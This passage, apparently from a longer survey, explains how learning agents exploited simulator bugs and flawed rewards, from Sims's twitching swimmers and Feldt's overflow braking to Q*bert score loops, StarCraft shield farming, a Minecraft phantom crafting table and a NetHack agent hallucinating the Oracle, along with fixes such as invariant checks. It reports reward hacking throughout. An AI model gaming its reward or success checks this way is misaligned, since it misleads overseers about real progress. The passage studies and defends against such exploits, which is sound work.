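Baker and colleagues tested what the players had learned by giving them five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of objects. They replaced the last layer of the trained network and continued training on each task. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained by count-based exploration and trained another from scratch.

| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
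|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide behind walls to the left or right, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
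| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, reached slightly later |

In object counting, unlike in the other tasks, the agent couldn't move, its network stayed frozen, and only a small new network learned to read the answer from the agent's memory.

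Most surprisingly, building shelters over hundreds of millions of games gave the hiders no advantage in building one around a cylinder. OpenAI wrote that the players clearly had the skill of moving boxes precisely but could not use it in another context with only a small amount of extra training.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were *entangled*. The same parameters in the players' network may handle pushing the box, avoiding seekers and tracking the preparation time, so further training can't easily change one without disturbing the others. A person, by contrast, can think about pushing a box separately from the reason for pushing it. The researchers think the players reused only the network's general representation of objects and places in the successful tests, while the shelter test would have required the skill itself.

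Another of their experiments, which repeated the tests with networks saved at each of the six stages, fits this explanation. On lock and return, which needs memory and navigation, the network from the last stage did 20% better than the one from the first. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference, and a network from before the hiders had built any forts did about as well as the later ones. Practice at building forts therefore probably wasn't what helped with the blueprint task.

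The tests may also have made the skill harder to detect. They had no opponents or preparation phase, and the program set the corresponding inputs to zero. If the network had learned to build only when the clock was running and seekers were about to wake up, it would not have received its usual signal to start. That would still be a failure to transfer, but slightly different training might fix it.

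The players coped much better with changes inside the game. Without further training, they could play with four to six hiders instead of at most three, or with three or four ramps instead of two, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. Extra boxes made even less difference.

### Is it tool use?

Whether this counts as tool use depends on how much the term implies. Biologists often define it by behaviour. Baker and colleagues cite a standard reference, *Animal Tool Behavior*, by Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck. Its definition requires, roughly, that an animal handles an object, positions it properly and uses it to change something else or its own situation, but the animal doesn't have to understand why the object works.

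A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it meets this definition, as does one that rides a box. Forts are a less clear case, because biologists often treat nests and similar structures as construction rather than tool use. The players could not shape tools, as New Caledonian crows do when they make hooks, because no command in the game changes an object's shape.

People often expect more than this when they hear that an animal uses tools. They imagine it working out that a stick would help with an unfamiliar problem. In Quanta Magazine, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether this kind of research aims to imitate evolution, which fits agents to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never met.

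The transfer tests support the first description. Hiders reliably build forts in arenas they have never seen, but the skill helps them little when the fort's purpose changes. Igor Mordatch, one of the project's researchers, told the magazine that the behaviour looked humanlike but that it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge as humans do. Baker said the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

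The behavioural definition is more useful for predicting what a learning agent will do. The seekers got into the forts by surfing, whether or not they could have used a box to solve a new puzzle.

### Later versions of the game

Forts and ramps have reappeared since 2019, often at a much lower cost, but usually in simpler games or with more help.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, reproduced ramp use on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. Their method starts with easy versions of a task and adds harder ones close to those the agent has just mastered. After 25 million time steps, the seeker got into the room 99.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% when training drew tasks evenly from the whole range. However, the hider never moved, and the seeker was rewarded for entering the room.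 The researchers had set up a problem that arose in the original game from the hiders' forts, so the result shows that an agent can learn a known trick with little computing power, but not that it can discover one that way.

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), a small study, also relies on a planned increase in difficulty. The game moves the hiders to a harder level once their reward passes a threshold.

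DeepMind tried to get skills to transfer by training agents on far more kinds of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and combines simple conditions, such as holding a sphere or seeing an opponent, into goals. Their agents trained on 700,000 different games. An agent may play each game many times, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 500 million. The agents played hide-and-seek well at the first attempt, although it was not among the games they had trained on.

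The researchers also observed trial-and-error experimentation and "simple tool use". After another 100 million training steps on a new task, which took about half an hour, the agents' performance often rose sharply, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. These results are much better than those from OpenAI's transfer tests. The tasks and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results support Baker and colleagues' expectation that more varied training would produce more reusable skills.

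Simulation has also become far faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt hide-and-seek in Madrona, which runs thousands of arenas at once on a graphics card. Their version simulates 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's published version on a desktop processor. They estimate that one card could get through the 115 billion steps of the original experiment in about a day and a half, with the first forts and ramp use appearing in under four hours.

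This is a projection from the simulator's speed and some preliminary training, and they didn't run the whole experiment. Madrona also has its own physics code. Surfing could well reappear if the new version lets players push themselves along in mid-air, but there is no particular reason to expect ramps to go through walls in the same way. A faster simulator lets many more researchers make rare discoveries, and some of those discoveries will be bugs specific to that simulator.

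The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), starts with a general-purpose AI model that already knows a great deal. The model plays one-against-one hide-and-seek from first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. The hider and the seeker learn by reviewing their games after every round of five and writing down lessons for the next round, while the underlying network stays the same. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). OpenAI's players had needed about 25 million games for the first and 100 million for the second. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

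*AgentGarten* warns against reading these numbers as a ratio of efficiency, because its agents already knew about ramps and walls and only had to learn to use them in this world. Their training data may also have included descriptions of OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI's researchers had also expected the two strategies it compares as milestones, shelters and ramps. Knowledge of ordinary objects helps a lot in finding those strategies. It is less clear that it helps with surfing, since anyone who knows how boxes normally behave would expect that standing on one and pushing wouldn't move you.

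## Simulated bodies that exploited errors in the physics

Twenty-five years before hide-and-seek, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design virtual creatures, varying both their bodies of rigid, jointed blocks and the small networks that drove the joints. A program let each creature swim, walk or jump for about ten simulated seconds and scored its speed or height. The best fifth of a typical population of 300 survived and produced the next generation. Many of the creatures that Sims published in 1994 move convincingly, with flippers or snake-like bodies. Others exploited faults in the simulation. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions video "bloopers" that show unexpected ways of cheating.

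### Why twitching pays

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, the simplest way to compute motion in steps. This method worked well for typical movements, but errors built up when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

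The Euler method assumes that velocity and acceleration stay the same throughout a time step. When a real weight on a spring swings outwards, it slows down continuously, but a simulated one keeps its old velocity until the step ends. It therefore moves slightly too far out, and the spring stores extra energy that nothing in the simulation supplied.

For a spring with frequency w (in radians per second) and a time step h, the method computes the new position x and velocity v as

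x_new = x + h × v

v_new = v − h × w² × x

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + w²x²). If we put in the new values, the terms that contain x × v cancel, and what remains is

E_new = (1 + w²h²) × E

The factor is always greater than 1, so the errors never average out. At wh = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. At wh = 0.01, it grows by only about 1% in 100 steps. If each step is a hundredth of a second, for example, wh = 0.1 describes a part that swings 1.6 times per second, and wh = 0.01 describes one that takes six seconds per swing. Over a ten-second test, the slow part's energy grows by about 10% and the fast part's grows about 21,000-fold.

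Water resistance counteracts this energy gain. If drag slows the part at a rate c, the factor becomes roughly 1 + w²h² − ch, so the energy grows only when w²h is larger than c. Doubling the speed of the twitch quadruples the error and leaves the drag term unchanged, so a fast enough twitch gains energy despite the drag.

The calculation should apply roughly to Sims's creatures, whose joints pushed back like springs at the ends of their range but were not simple springs. It may also explain why the twitching parts were small. Under Sims's published rules, a joint's strength depended on the cross-section of the larger part it connected, while a part's mass grew with its volume. A small flap on a large body could therefore get a very strong push for its weight.

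Sims's jumpers exploited a different error, in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. The forces between two parts of the same body should cancel, so a real animal could not launch itself this way.

### Small bodies, heavy braking and a wiggle

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by the number of cells in the body, using finer steps for large bodies because it treated them as less stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search exploited this by producing bodies of only a few cells, which the simulator ran in coarse steps. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine pushed them out with an upward force, which made the robots vibrate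 and drift swiftly across the floor.

If the push acts like a spring of stiffness k, a cell that is already at depth d when the engine detects it gains ½kd² of energy without having compressed the spring on the way in. A cell moving at speed v can sink as far as vh in one step of length h, so the added energy grows with the square of the time step, as it does in the Euler method.

The designers meant the number of cells to determine a robot's shape, but it also determined the accuracy of the physics, so the search could control a simulator setting. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, changed the formula for the time step and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

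In 1997, Robert Feldt came across a fault in a simulator's arithmetic while evolving programs to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. An aircraft hooks onto a cable connected to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but almost immediately he got programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

These programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. For example, the largest value a 16-bit whole number can hold is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, so a force of zero was ideal. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but ordinary floating-point numbers become infinite when they get too large, so the program probably converted the force to a whole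 number.

The quick discovery makes sense because the exploit didn't depend on learning intermediate behaviors first. A random controller might produce very hard braking early on, though a human engineer would avoid it.

Players of NERO, a video game released in 2005, train robot soldiers that evolve while the game is running, and put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in Torque, the game's third-party engine. After the team closed the loophole, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

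### Walking without feet

Some bodies evolved equally odd ways to move that did not depend on errors in the physics. Before Sims's creatures learned to walk, they evolved to be tall and stiff and fell over, which gave them a high average speed over the ground. Some added a somersault to get further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah, who evolved jumping creatures in another simulator, tried scoring them by how high their lowest block rose. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

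Designers often prevent such behaviour with a rule that ends the episode when a walker falls. In the standard simulated humanoid task, the program resets the robot once its torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor collects penalties for wasted energy, and the algorithm may attribute these to the earlier good steps.

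Dharna and colleagues describe what happened when Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the rule. Their algorithm looks for many different gaits and sorts them by the share of time each foot touches the ground. The researchers had assumed a share of zero was impossible, but the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, as if it were gliding, and the share for each foot was close to zero.

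In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a large stock of gaits from which a damaged six-legged robot could choose, so their algorithm searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of foot contact. They too thought that no gait could have zero contact on all six feet, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Its measured foot contact was exactly zero because the measurement left out the first few tenths of a second.

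Dharna and colleagues take the resemblance as evidence that RL and evolutionary algorithms routinely find similar exploits. But the two searches also shared a goal, since both were designed to collect gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none. An agent rewarded only for speed would have no particular reason to keep its feet off the ground.

Dharna and colleagues also group the humanoid with agents that exploit bugs in a physics engine, but they don't identify a bug. A body can slide on its hips without breaking any law of physics, although its speed depends on friction, which simulators only approximate. The humanoid kept the same joints and motors, but removing one line from the task changed the rule about falling and made many new movements possible on the floor.

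An evolutionary search can also compensate for a motor that was disabled by mistake. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks that moved a simulated robot arm to a target. After a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly moved its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little, and repeated this until it reached the target. The researchers discovered the bug by watching this behaviour.

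### Pegs that pass through walls

Newer engines have much better integrators than Sims's first simulator, and most of their errors now come from simulating contact. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists three that a policy can learn to exploit: bodies that overlap, numerical jitter that produces false impulses, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Hiders that pushed ramps through the arena wall exploited one of these errors. The time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the contacts determine which errors a policy can find during training.

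Putting a peg into a tight hole is a good test of whether policies exploit physics errors, because letting the peg overlap the sides slightly makes the task much easier. *Midas* (2022) compares policies trained in Bullet, a widely used physics engine, with those trained in a new simulator that never lets bodies intersect. After about 20 rounds of training, the Bullet policy succeeded in around 75% of attempts, but in many of these the peg visibly cut into the container. In most of the Bullet tests, the peg left the small region where it fits without touching the sides. With the policy trained in the new simulator, the peg never overlapped the container, and over 90% of attempts succeeded.

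Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, dealt with the same problem in Isaac Gym, a simulator from NVIDIA that runs on graphics processors. Their pegs had 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance. Rather than replace the engine, they measured its errors during training. For each episode, a program tested 1,000 points of the peg and recorded the greatest depth d at which any of them lay inside the socket's solid material. If d was more than 1 millimetre, the algorithm ignored the episode's reward. Otherwise it multiplied the reward by

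1 − tanh(d / ε)

where ε sets how strict the penalty is. The multiplier is 1 when there is no overlap and shrinks as the overlap deepens.

Policies trained this way inserted the peg in 84.9 to 87.6% of trials. Success stayed below 40% without the check, and also when Tang and colleagues used only the cut-off or only the multiplier. The gap appeared whether they counted every insertion or only those with less than half a millimetre of overlap. Besides inflating the score, the errors seem to have led the training towards policies that were bad at the task even in the simulator, where they could exploit those errors.

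The evidence for recent exploits in MuJoCo is weaker. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes simulated hoppers and walkers that come to vibrate their joints and lean because this increases their forward speed, and attributes the behaviour to small inaccuracies in the simulator. The vibration could well be a modern version of Sims's twitching, but a reward for speed would encourage leaning forward even in a perfect simulator.

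### Better arithmetic

The most direct way to prevent the exploit found by Sims's swimmers is to use a more accurate integrator. His published simulator used a *Runge–Kutta* method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the error is too large. On the spring with wh = 0.1, a standard method of this type changes the energy by roughly one part in a million over 100 steps, whereas the Euler method increases it 2.7-fold.

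Another improvement, which takes much less computation, is to update the velocity first and use the new velocity to move the weight. The energy of the spring then fluctuates but doesn't keep growing, as long as wh is below 2. A creature that twitches fast enough to exceed that limit can still make the simulation blow up. No integrator would have prevented Feldt's overflow or the robots that climbed walls, because those faults did not come from how the program added up smooth motion.

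### Checking what physics forbids

Designers can instead check *invariants*, which are quantities that physics keeps constant or allows to change only in certain ways. They don't need to know about the particular bug to do this. A creature's energy can rise only by as much as its muscles and outside forces supply. Its total momentum can change only through outside forces, so a jumper that takes off by hitting itself fails the check. Stopping an aircraft takes a force that matches its loss of speed, so a recorded force of zero would have revealed the overflow.

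*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a related check for tests of robot policies. It compares speeds rather than energies, and the fault it uncovered harms the policies instead of helping them. In one episode, a robot correctly places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flies out, so the test records a failure by the robot. For a can of 10 grams, that jump adds 2.4 joules with no physical source.

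SimuGuard checks every step for an object that has recently touched something and whose velocity changes by at least 0.35 metres per second in that step. It discards cases that a fall explains, by comparing the object's speed with √(2gΔz), the speed gained in a drop of height Δz. It also discards cases where the robot pushed the object indirectly, for example by shoving the basket.

Zhou and colleagues traced the flying cans to a constant in the PhysX physics engine. When PhysX computes the distance between two shapes, it treats triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as if they had no area, and small pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below that limit. The engine then calculates an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that are really about 1.5 centimetres apart, and corrects it in one step, which means moving 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds, a speed of 5.4 metres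 per second. With a much smaller limit, the robot succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and no objects flew off.

A quicker fix would be to cap the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies. But a cap of 1 metre per second throughout each episode reduced success on another basket task from 90% to 50%.

Such checks raise many false alarms. Engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can task, but on two other sets of tasks only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real. Thresholds can also miss errors that build up gradually. An error that added 0.3 metres per second at every step would stay below SimuGuard's limit, yet it would add 75 metres per second in one second. A swimmer that gains energy by twitching need not touch anything, so SimuGuard would not examine it.

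A full check of energy and momentum would reveal the swimmer's exploit but not that of the humanoid on its hips, whose movements may be entirely consistent with the laws of physics. It probably wouldn't reveal box surfing either, since the designers had defined the player's push as a legitimate outside force.

### Scripts and learning agents as testers

Another way to find faults is to run a fixed script whose correct result is known. If a scripted robot with exact knowledge of every object's position puts a can in a basket and the can flies out, the simulator is probably at fault. RoboTwin, the benchmark in which cans flew out this way, already ran such a script before each test, but only to choose scenes, and it skipped any scene in which the script failed. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the physics engine had thrown an object.

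Scripts also make only the movements that somebody thought of, and few people would write one that twitches a fin at full speed or wiggles up a wall. Learning agents try far more movements. Feldt drew this lesson from his work on aircraft and proposed evolutionary search as a way to test software. Sims was less enthusiastic, and called evolutionary search a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily a practical one.

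*dm_control* (2020) describes a widely used set of simulated control tasks whose developers deliberately checked for exploits. They ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the design until they were satisfied that the physics was stable and that agents could not exploit it. This tests a simulator with the same kind of search it will face in later use, though rare exploits can still go undetected.

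The result also depends on the reward the testers use. An agent rewarded for leaving a can in a basket would tend to avoid movements that trigger the PhysX fault and make the can fly out, but an agent rewarded for throwing the can as far as possible would have reason to learn them.

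## Video games: bugs found in Q*bert, StarCraft II, Minecraft and NetHack

Commercial video games get far more testing than most research simulators, first from their makers and then from years of public play, but learning agents have still found tricks in them that surprised experienced researchers. In Q*bert, an arcade game from 1982, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while being chased by enemies. In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg reported that a very simple learning program had found two exploits in the Atari version, including a bug they could not explain.

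### Two exploits in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a basic *evolution strategy* from the 1970s could compete with a newer one on eight Atari games. An evolution strategy is a form of evolutionary search that gradually shifts a single list of numbers. In this case, the numbers were the 1.7 million parameters of a network that turns screen images into joystick moves. At each step, the program makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and has each copy play one episode. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the original towards the best 50:

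θ_new = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the list of parameters, σ sets the size of the noise, ε₁ is the noise in the best copy, ε₂ the noise in the second best, and so on. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are proportional to log 50.5 − log(rank), so the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth almost none.

A copy's weight does not depend on how far it leads the others. A copy that wins with a million points gets the same 8% as one that narrowly wins with 10,000. A single lucky discovery therefore changes the network only a little, and the trick survives only if the averaged network can still perform it or later copies find it again.

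Each training run took 10 hours on 400 processors. The team trained on each game three times, with the same settings but different random numbers, and found the exploits by watching the trained agents play.

In one Q*bert exploit, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits at the edge of the pyramid until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off. The enemy jumps after it and dies. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, so it can repeat the cycle. As with the circling boat in CoastRunners, this is a reward flaw, because the agent keeps scoring without making any progress in the game.

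Two design choices made this loop easier to learn. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let a training episode continue after the agent lost a life, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Many Atari experiments end the episode at the first lost life, which would make jumping off the pyramid a poor move. They also used the game's full score. RL researchers sometimes cap each reward at 1, which would make killing an enemy worth no more than changing the colour of a cube.

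The other exploit relies on a bug. The agent completes the first level and then hops between platforms in a seemingly random order. The game doesn't advance to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to almost a million before the episode reaches its time limit. The researchers wrote that they did not know why this happens.

Only one of the three runs appears to have found this bug. The team tested the final network from each run in 30 games:

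| Run | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The best run's network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 games, so its average score does not describe a typical game. Eight scores just under a million and 22 low ones produce roughly this average and spread. The games differed only in how long the program waited, up to 30 steps, before the agent took over, and that was enough to determine whether the network scored a few thousand points or nearly a million.

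A team that trained only once or stopped early could easily have missed the bug, since none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points after the first two hours. OpenAI's newer evolution strategy reached 12,775 points in its best run with the same computing budget.

An evolution strategy may have an advantage over ordinary RL in finding bugs that take a long series of strange moves to trigger. An RL agent usually explores by varying individual moves, whereas an evolution strategy makes altered copies of the network and keeps each one fixed for a whole game. Each copy therefore plays with its own consistent habits, some of them odd.

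### StarCraft II: letting the game do the fighting

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark from 2019, consists of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit in an army, so winning takes precise control and teamwork. Dharna and colleagues collected accounts of two exploits from the researchers who built the benchmark.

The first, described by Mikayel Samvelyan, came from a reward for damaging enemies. The designers counted any loss of hit points or shield points as damage, but units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields. If an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, killing it immediately earns 150 points of damage, but the agents can earn another 50 each time they hold back and let the shield refill. The agents learned to do this instead of killing their enemies.

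In the second, the hand-over mentioned earlier, agents ran out of the area where the training software controlled them, and StarCraft II's built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster recalls that this appeared in the first experiments without such intermediate rewards. The reward was rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to win battles until they watched the games. The problem couldn't be seen in the reward curve because the armies really were winning.

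Rewarding agents for winning probably encouraged this exploit. Untrained agents seldom beat an enemy army, so they get little reward to learn from. Leaving the area takes no teamwork and little skill, and random movement sometimes achieves it. If armies that left won much more often than armies that stayed, leaving may well have been the agents' first reliable source of reward.

### Minecraft: items that nobody crafted

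Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek project, later worked with other OpenAI researchers on agents for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave their agents nearly the same keyboard and mouse controls that human players use, at 20 actions per second.

With these controls, an agent acting at random in Minecraft almost never does anything useful by chance. To collect a single log, a player already facing a tree must attack it for 60 actions in a row. An agent that presses attack at random half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about 1 in a billion billion.

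The researchers therefore first trained a network to imitate human players in about 70,000 hours of online videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so a second network inferred them after training on about 2,000 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The researchers then used RL to train the first network to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for the items needed along the way. For example, the first crafting table earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8.

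Dharna and colleagues report that the agent found a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book. Normally, when a player clicks on an item in the book, the game lays out the ingredients in a crafting grid. If the player closes the inventory before the grid fills up, the item can appear in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it. The player can't use this item, and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as an item the agent had obtained.

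The agent used the glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table without getting a real one. A player needs a real table to make a wooden pickaxe, and needs a pickaxe to mine stone and ore, so the agent could not make any later progress without one. The reward probably made it harder to recover, because the agent could earn it for only one crafting table. Making a real table afterwards would have earned nothing by itself, so the agent no longer had an important intermediate reward on the way to the pickaxe.

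#### Why early-game training helped

Another agent avoided the glitch. Before RL, its network had received extra training on about 3,000 hours of video showing the first five minutes of new games, when players spend much of their time gathering wood and making tables and simple tools. When RL began, the network already made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general imitator.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to the early-game model's stronger tendency to craft things properly. The general imitator made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, or about one in every 32 ten-minute episodes. Real crafting was so rare that even an uncommon glitch could compete with it.

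Baker and colleagues also penalised each agent for moving away from the behaviour of its starting model, so that it would not forget skills before they became useful. Both agents had this penalty, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it kept one agent's behaviour close to that of players who constantly made tables and the other's close to that of players who did many different things.

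#### Why the glitch stops paying

The reward an agent loses by taking a phantom table depends on what it could have done with a real one. The items that come after the table, up to and including an iron pickaxe, are worth up to 20 points in total. An agent that can't yet make any of them loses nothing, while an agent that makes them regularly loses most of its reward.

The wooden pickaxe shows how this changes during training. It is worth 1 point, and the algorithm discounts later rewards by 0.1% per action. Skilled human players make their first wooden tool about 420 actions after their first table, so the pickaxe's point is worth 0.999⁴²⁰, or about 0.66, when the agent makes the table. If the agent makes the pickaxe only once in 100 attempts, the real table's advantage is less than 0.01 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The advantage grows as the agent gets better at making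 the pickaxe and the items that follow.

By the end of training, the early-game agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Its total reward was about 25, compared with about 13 for the agent that started from the general imitator.

It is less clear how much of that gap the glitch explains. According to Dharna and colleagues, the general agent did not learn what it needed to make a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues, however, report that it made furnaces and mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, but never learned to smelt the ore. They attribute this to the general imitator being very unlikely to smelt iron to begin with. The later account may describe a different run. Some of the furnaces may also have been phantoms, which would have earned the furnace reward but could not have smelted anything, though neither group reports this.

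### NetHack: hallucinating the goal

Rewards are even sparser in the *oracle task* from the dungeon game NetHack. The agent earns 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, a character several levels down, and nothing before that. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to provide earlier rewards using a language model's knowledge of the game.

NetHack describes many events in short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of these messages and asked which one showed better play. They used its answers on about 500,000 pairs to train a small network that gives each message a score *r*. The agent then received an extra reward for each message that scored in the top half:

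r_extra = r / N³

*N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the original reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so the agent gains little by repeating one event. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of this extra reward and the points from the task.

Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, while Dharna and colleagues put the figure at 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers looked at how the agent played, they found it almost never left the first level.

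Instead, it survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a fungus-like monster. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes a player hallucinate and see monsters as other, randomly chosen monsters. The agent then went up to a monster and stood next to it without attacking, even if the monster attacked it. If the game happened to display that monster as the Oracle, the program that checked for success detected an Oracle beside the agent and marked the task complete.

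The high success rate is plausible because the agent can get many chances to see the Oracle. Suppose the game picks a new appearance for a monster every turn from 400 possibilities and the hallucination lasts 200 turns. An agent that stays next to one monster the whole time then has a 39% chance of seeing it appear as the Oracle. Attacking would normally be sensible, but killing the monster would end this chance.

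The extra reward helps explain how the agent found such a long sequence. The highest-scoring messages include several about killing monsters and some prompts to eat a corpse, so the agent was earning rewards for killing and finding food long before it saw a false Oracle. The extra reward also encouraged it to stay alive, which gave it more time to come across a yellow mold. The agent probably could only have learned the last step, leaving the monster alone, from the 50 points for completing the task.

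Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*. An agent trained only on the language model's preferences played cautiously and much like a person, and one trained only on the task's reward learned nothing useful. The exploit appeared when the researchers added the two rewards together.

The flaw was in the success check, which relied on how the monster looked. NetHack worked correctly, since hallucinations are supposed to disguise monsters. The researchers made another version of the task in which success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Their method solved that version too, though less often, so the agent could also learn to reach the real Oracle.

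### Better exploration and human knowledge

Klissarov and colleagues also tested three algorithms that reward novelty, including random network distillation, which OpenAI had tried in the hide-and-seek arena. None made meaningful progress on the oracle task, although they had the same opportunity to find the hallucination trick. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits just because earlier agents failed to find any.

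Agents completed the oracle task much more consistently when the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, judged the messages than when the 13-billion or 7-billion version did. The original check accepted hallucinated Oracles, so at least some of this improvement probably came from better use of the exploit.

Less advanced methods sometimes find exploits too. One run of a decades-old algorithm found the Q*bert bug, while two other runs of the same algorithm missed it. An agent has to reach the right part of the game to find a bug, and its exploration method and luck both affect whether it gets there.

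Human knowledge changes which parts of a game an agent reaches, sometimes in ways its designers can't predict. Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 without intending to change the meaning. Among other small changes, they asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the new instructions, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. They hadn't changed the wording to prevent the exploit, and a person comparing the two versions would have had little reason to expect such different behaviour.

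In another case, the language model's knowledge made agents less likely to kill their own pet, which most players would dislike doing. NetHack players start with a pet that helps them fight. Agents trained on the game's score killed the pet 99.4% of the time, because this earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters the agent could have killed itself. Agents trained only on the language model's preferences killed it 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs, and still scored higher.

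Human knowledge can also encourage actions that an agent can't perform. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to human players, but the action space in the game-score task lacked the commands for using these items. When the researchers removed the division by N³, agents got stuck in endless loops, seeking out objects they couldn't use.

The Minecraft results suggest that the amount of human knowledge an agent learns from matters less than whether it covers the step where the agent might use the exploit. Both agents had learned from the same 70,000 hours of video, but the one that avoided the phantom table had extra training on the part of the game where people make real tables.

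### Using RL to find bugs on purpose

To find such faults before players do, many game studios test with scripted agents. These often move along a *navigation mesh*, a map of the surfaces where characters are supposed to walk. Like the scripted robots that test simulators, these agents rarely go anywhere the designers didn't expect.

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with RL at the games company Electronic Arts. They built small levels with deliberate faults. One level had a wall without a *collision mesh*, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, so players could walk through it. Another had five spots where a player would get stuck.

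The learning agents had no navigation mesh. They could move, turn and jump like a player using a game controller, and they sensed their surroundings through 12 distance measurements. They earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away from it.

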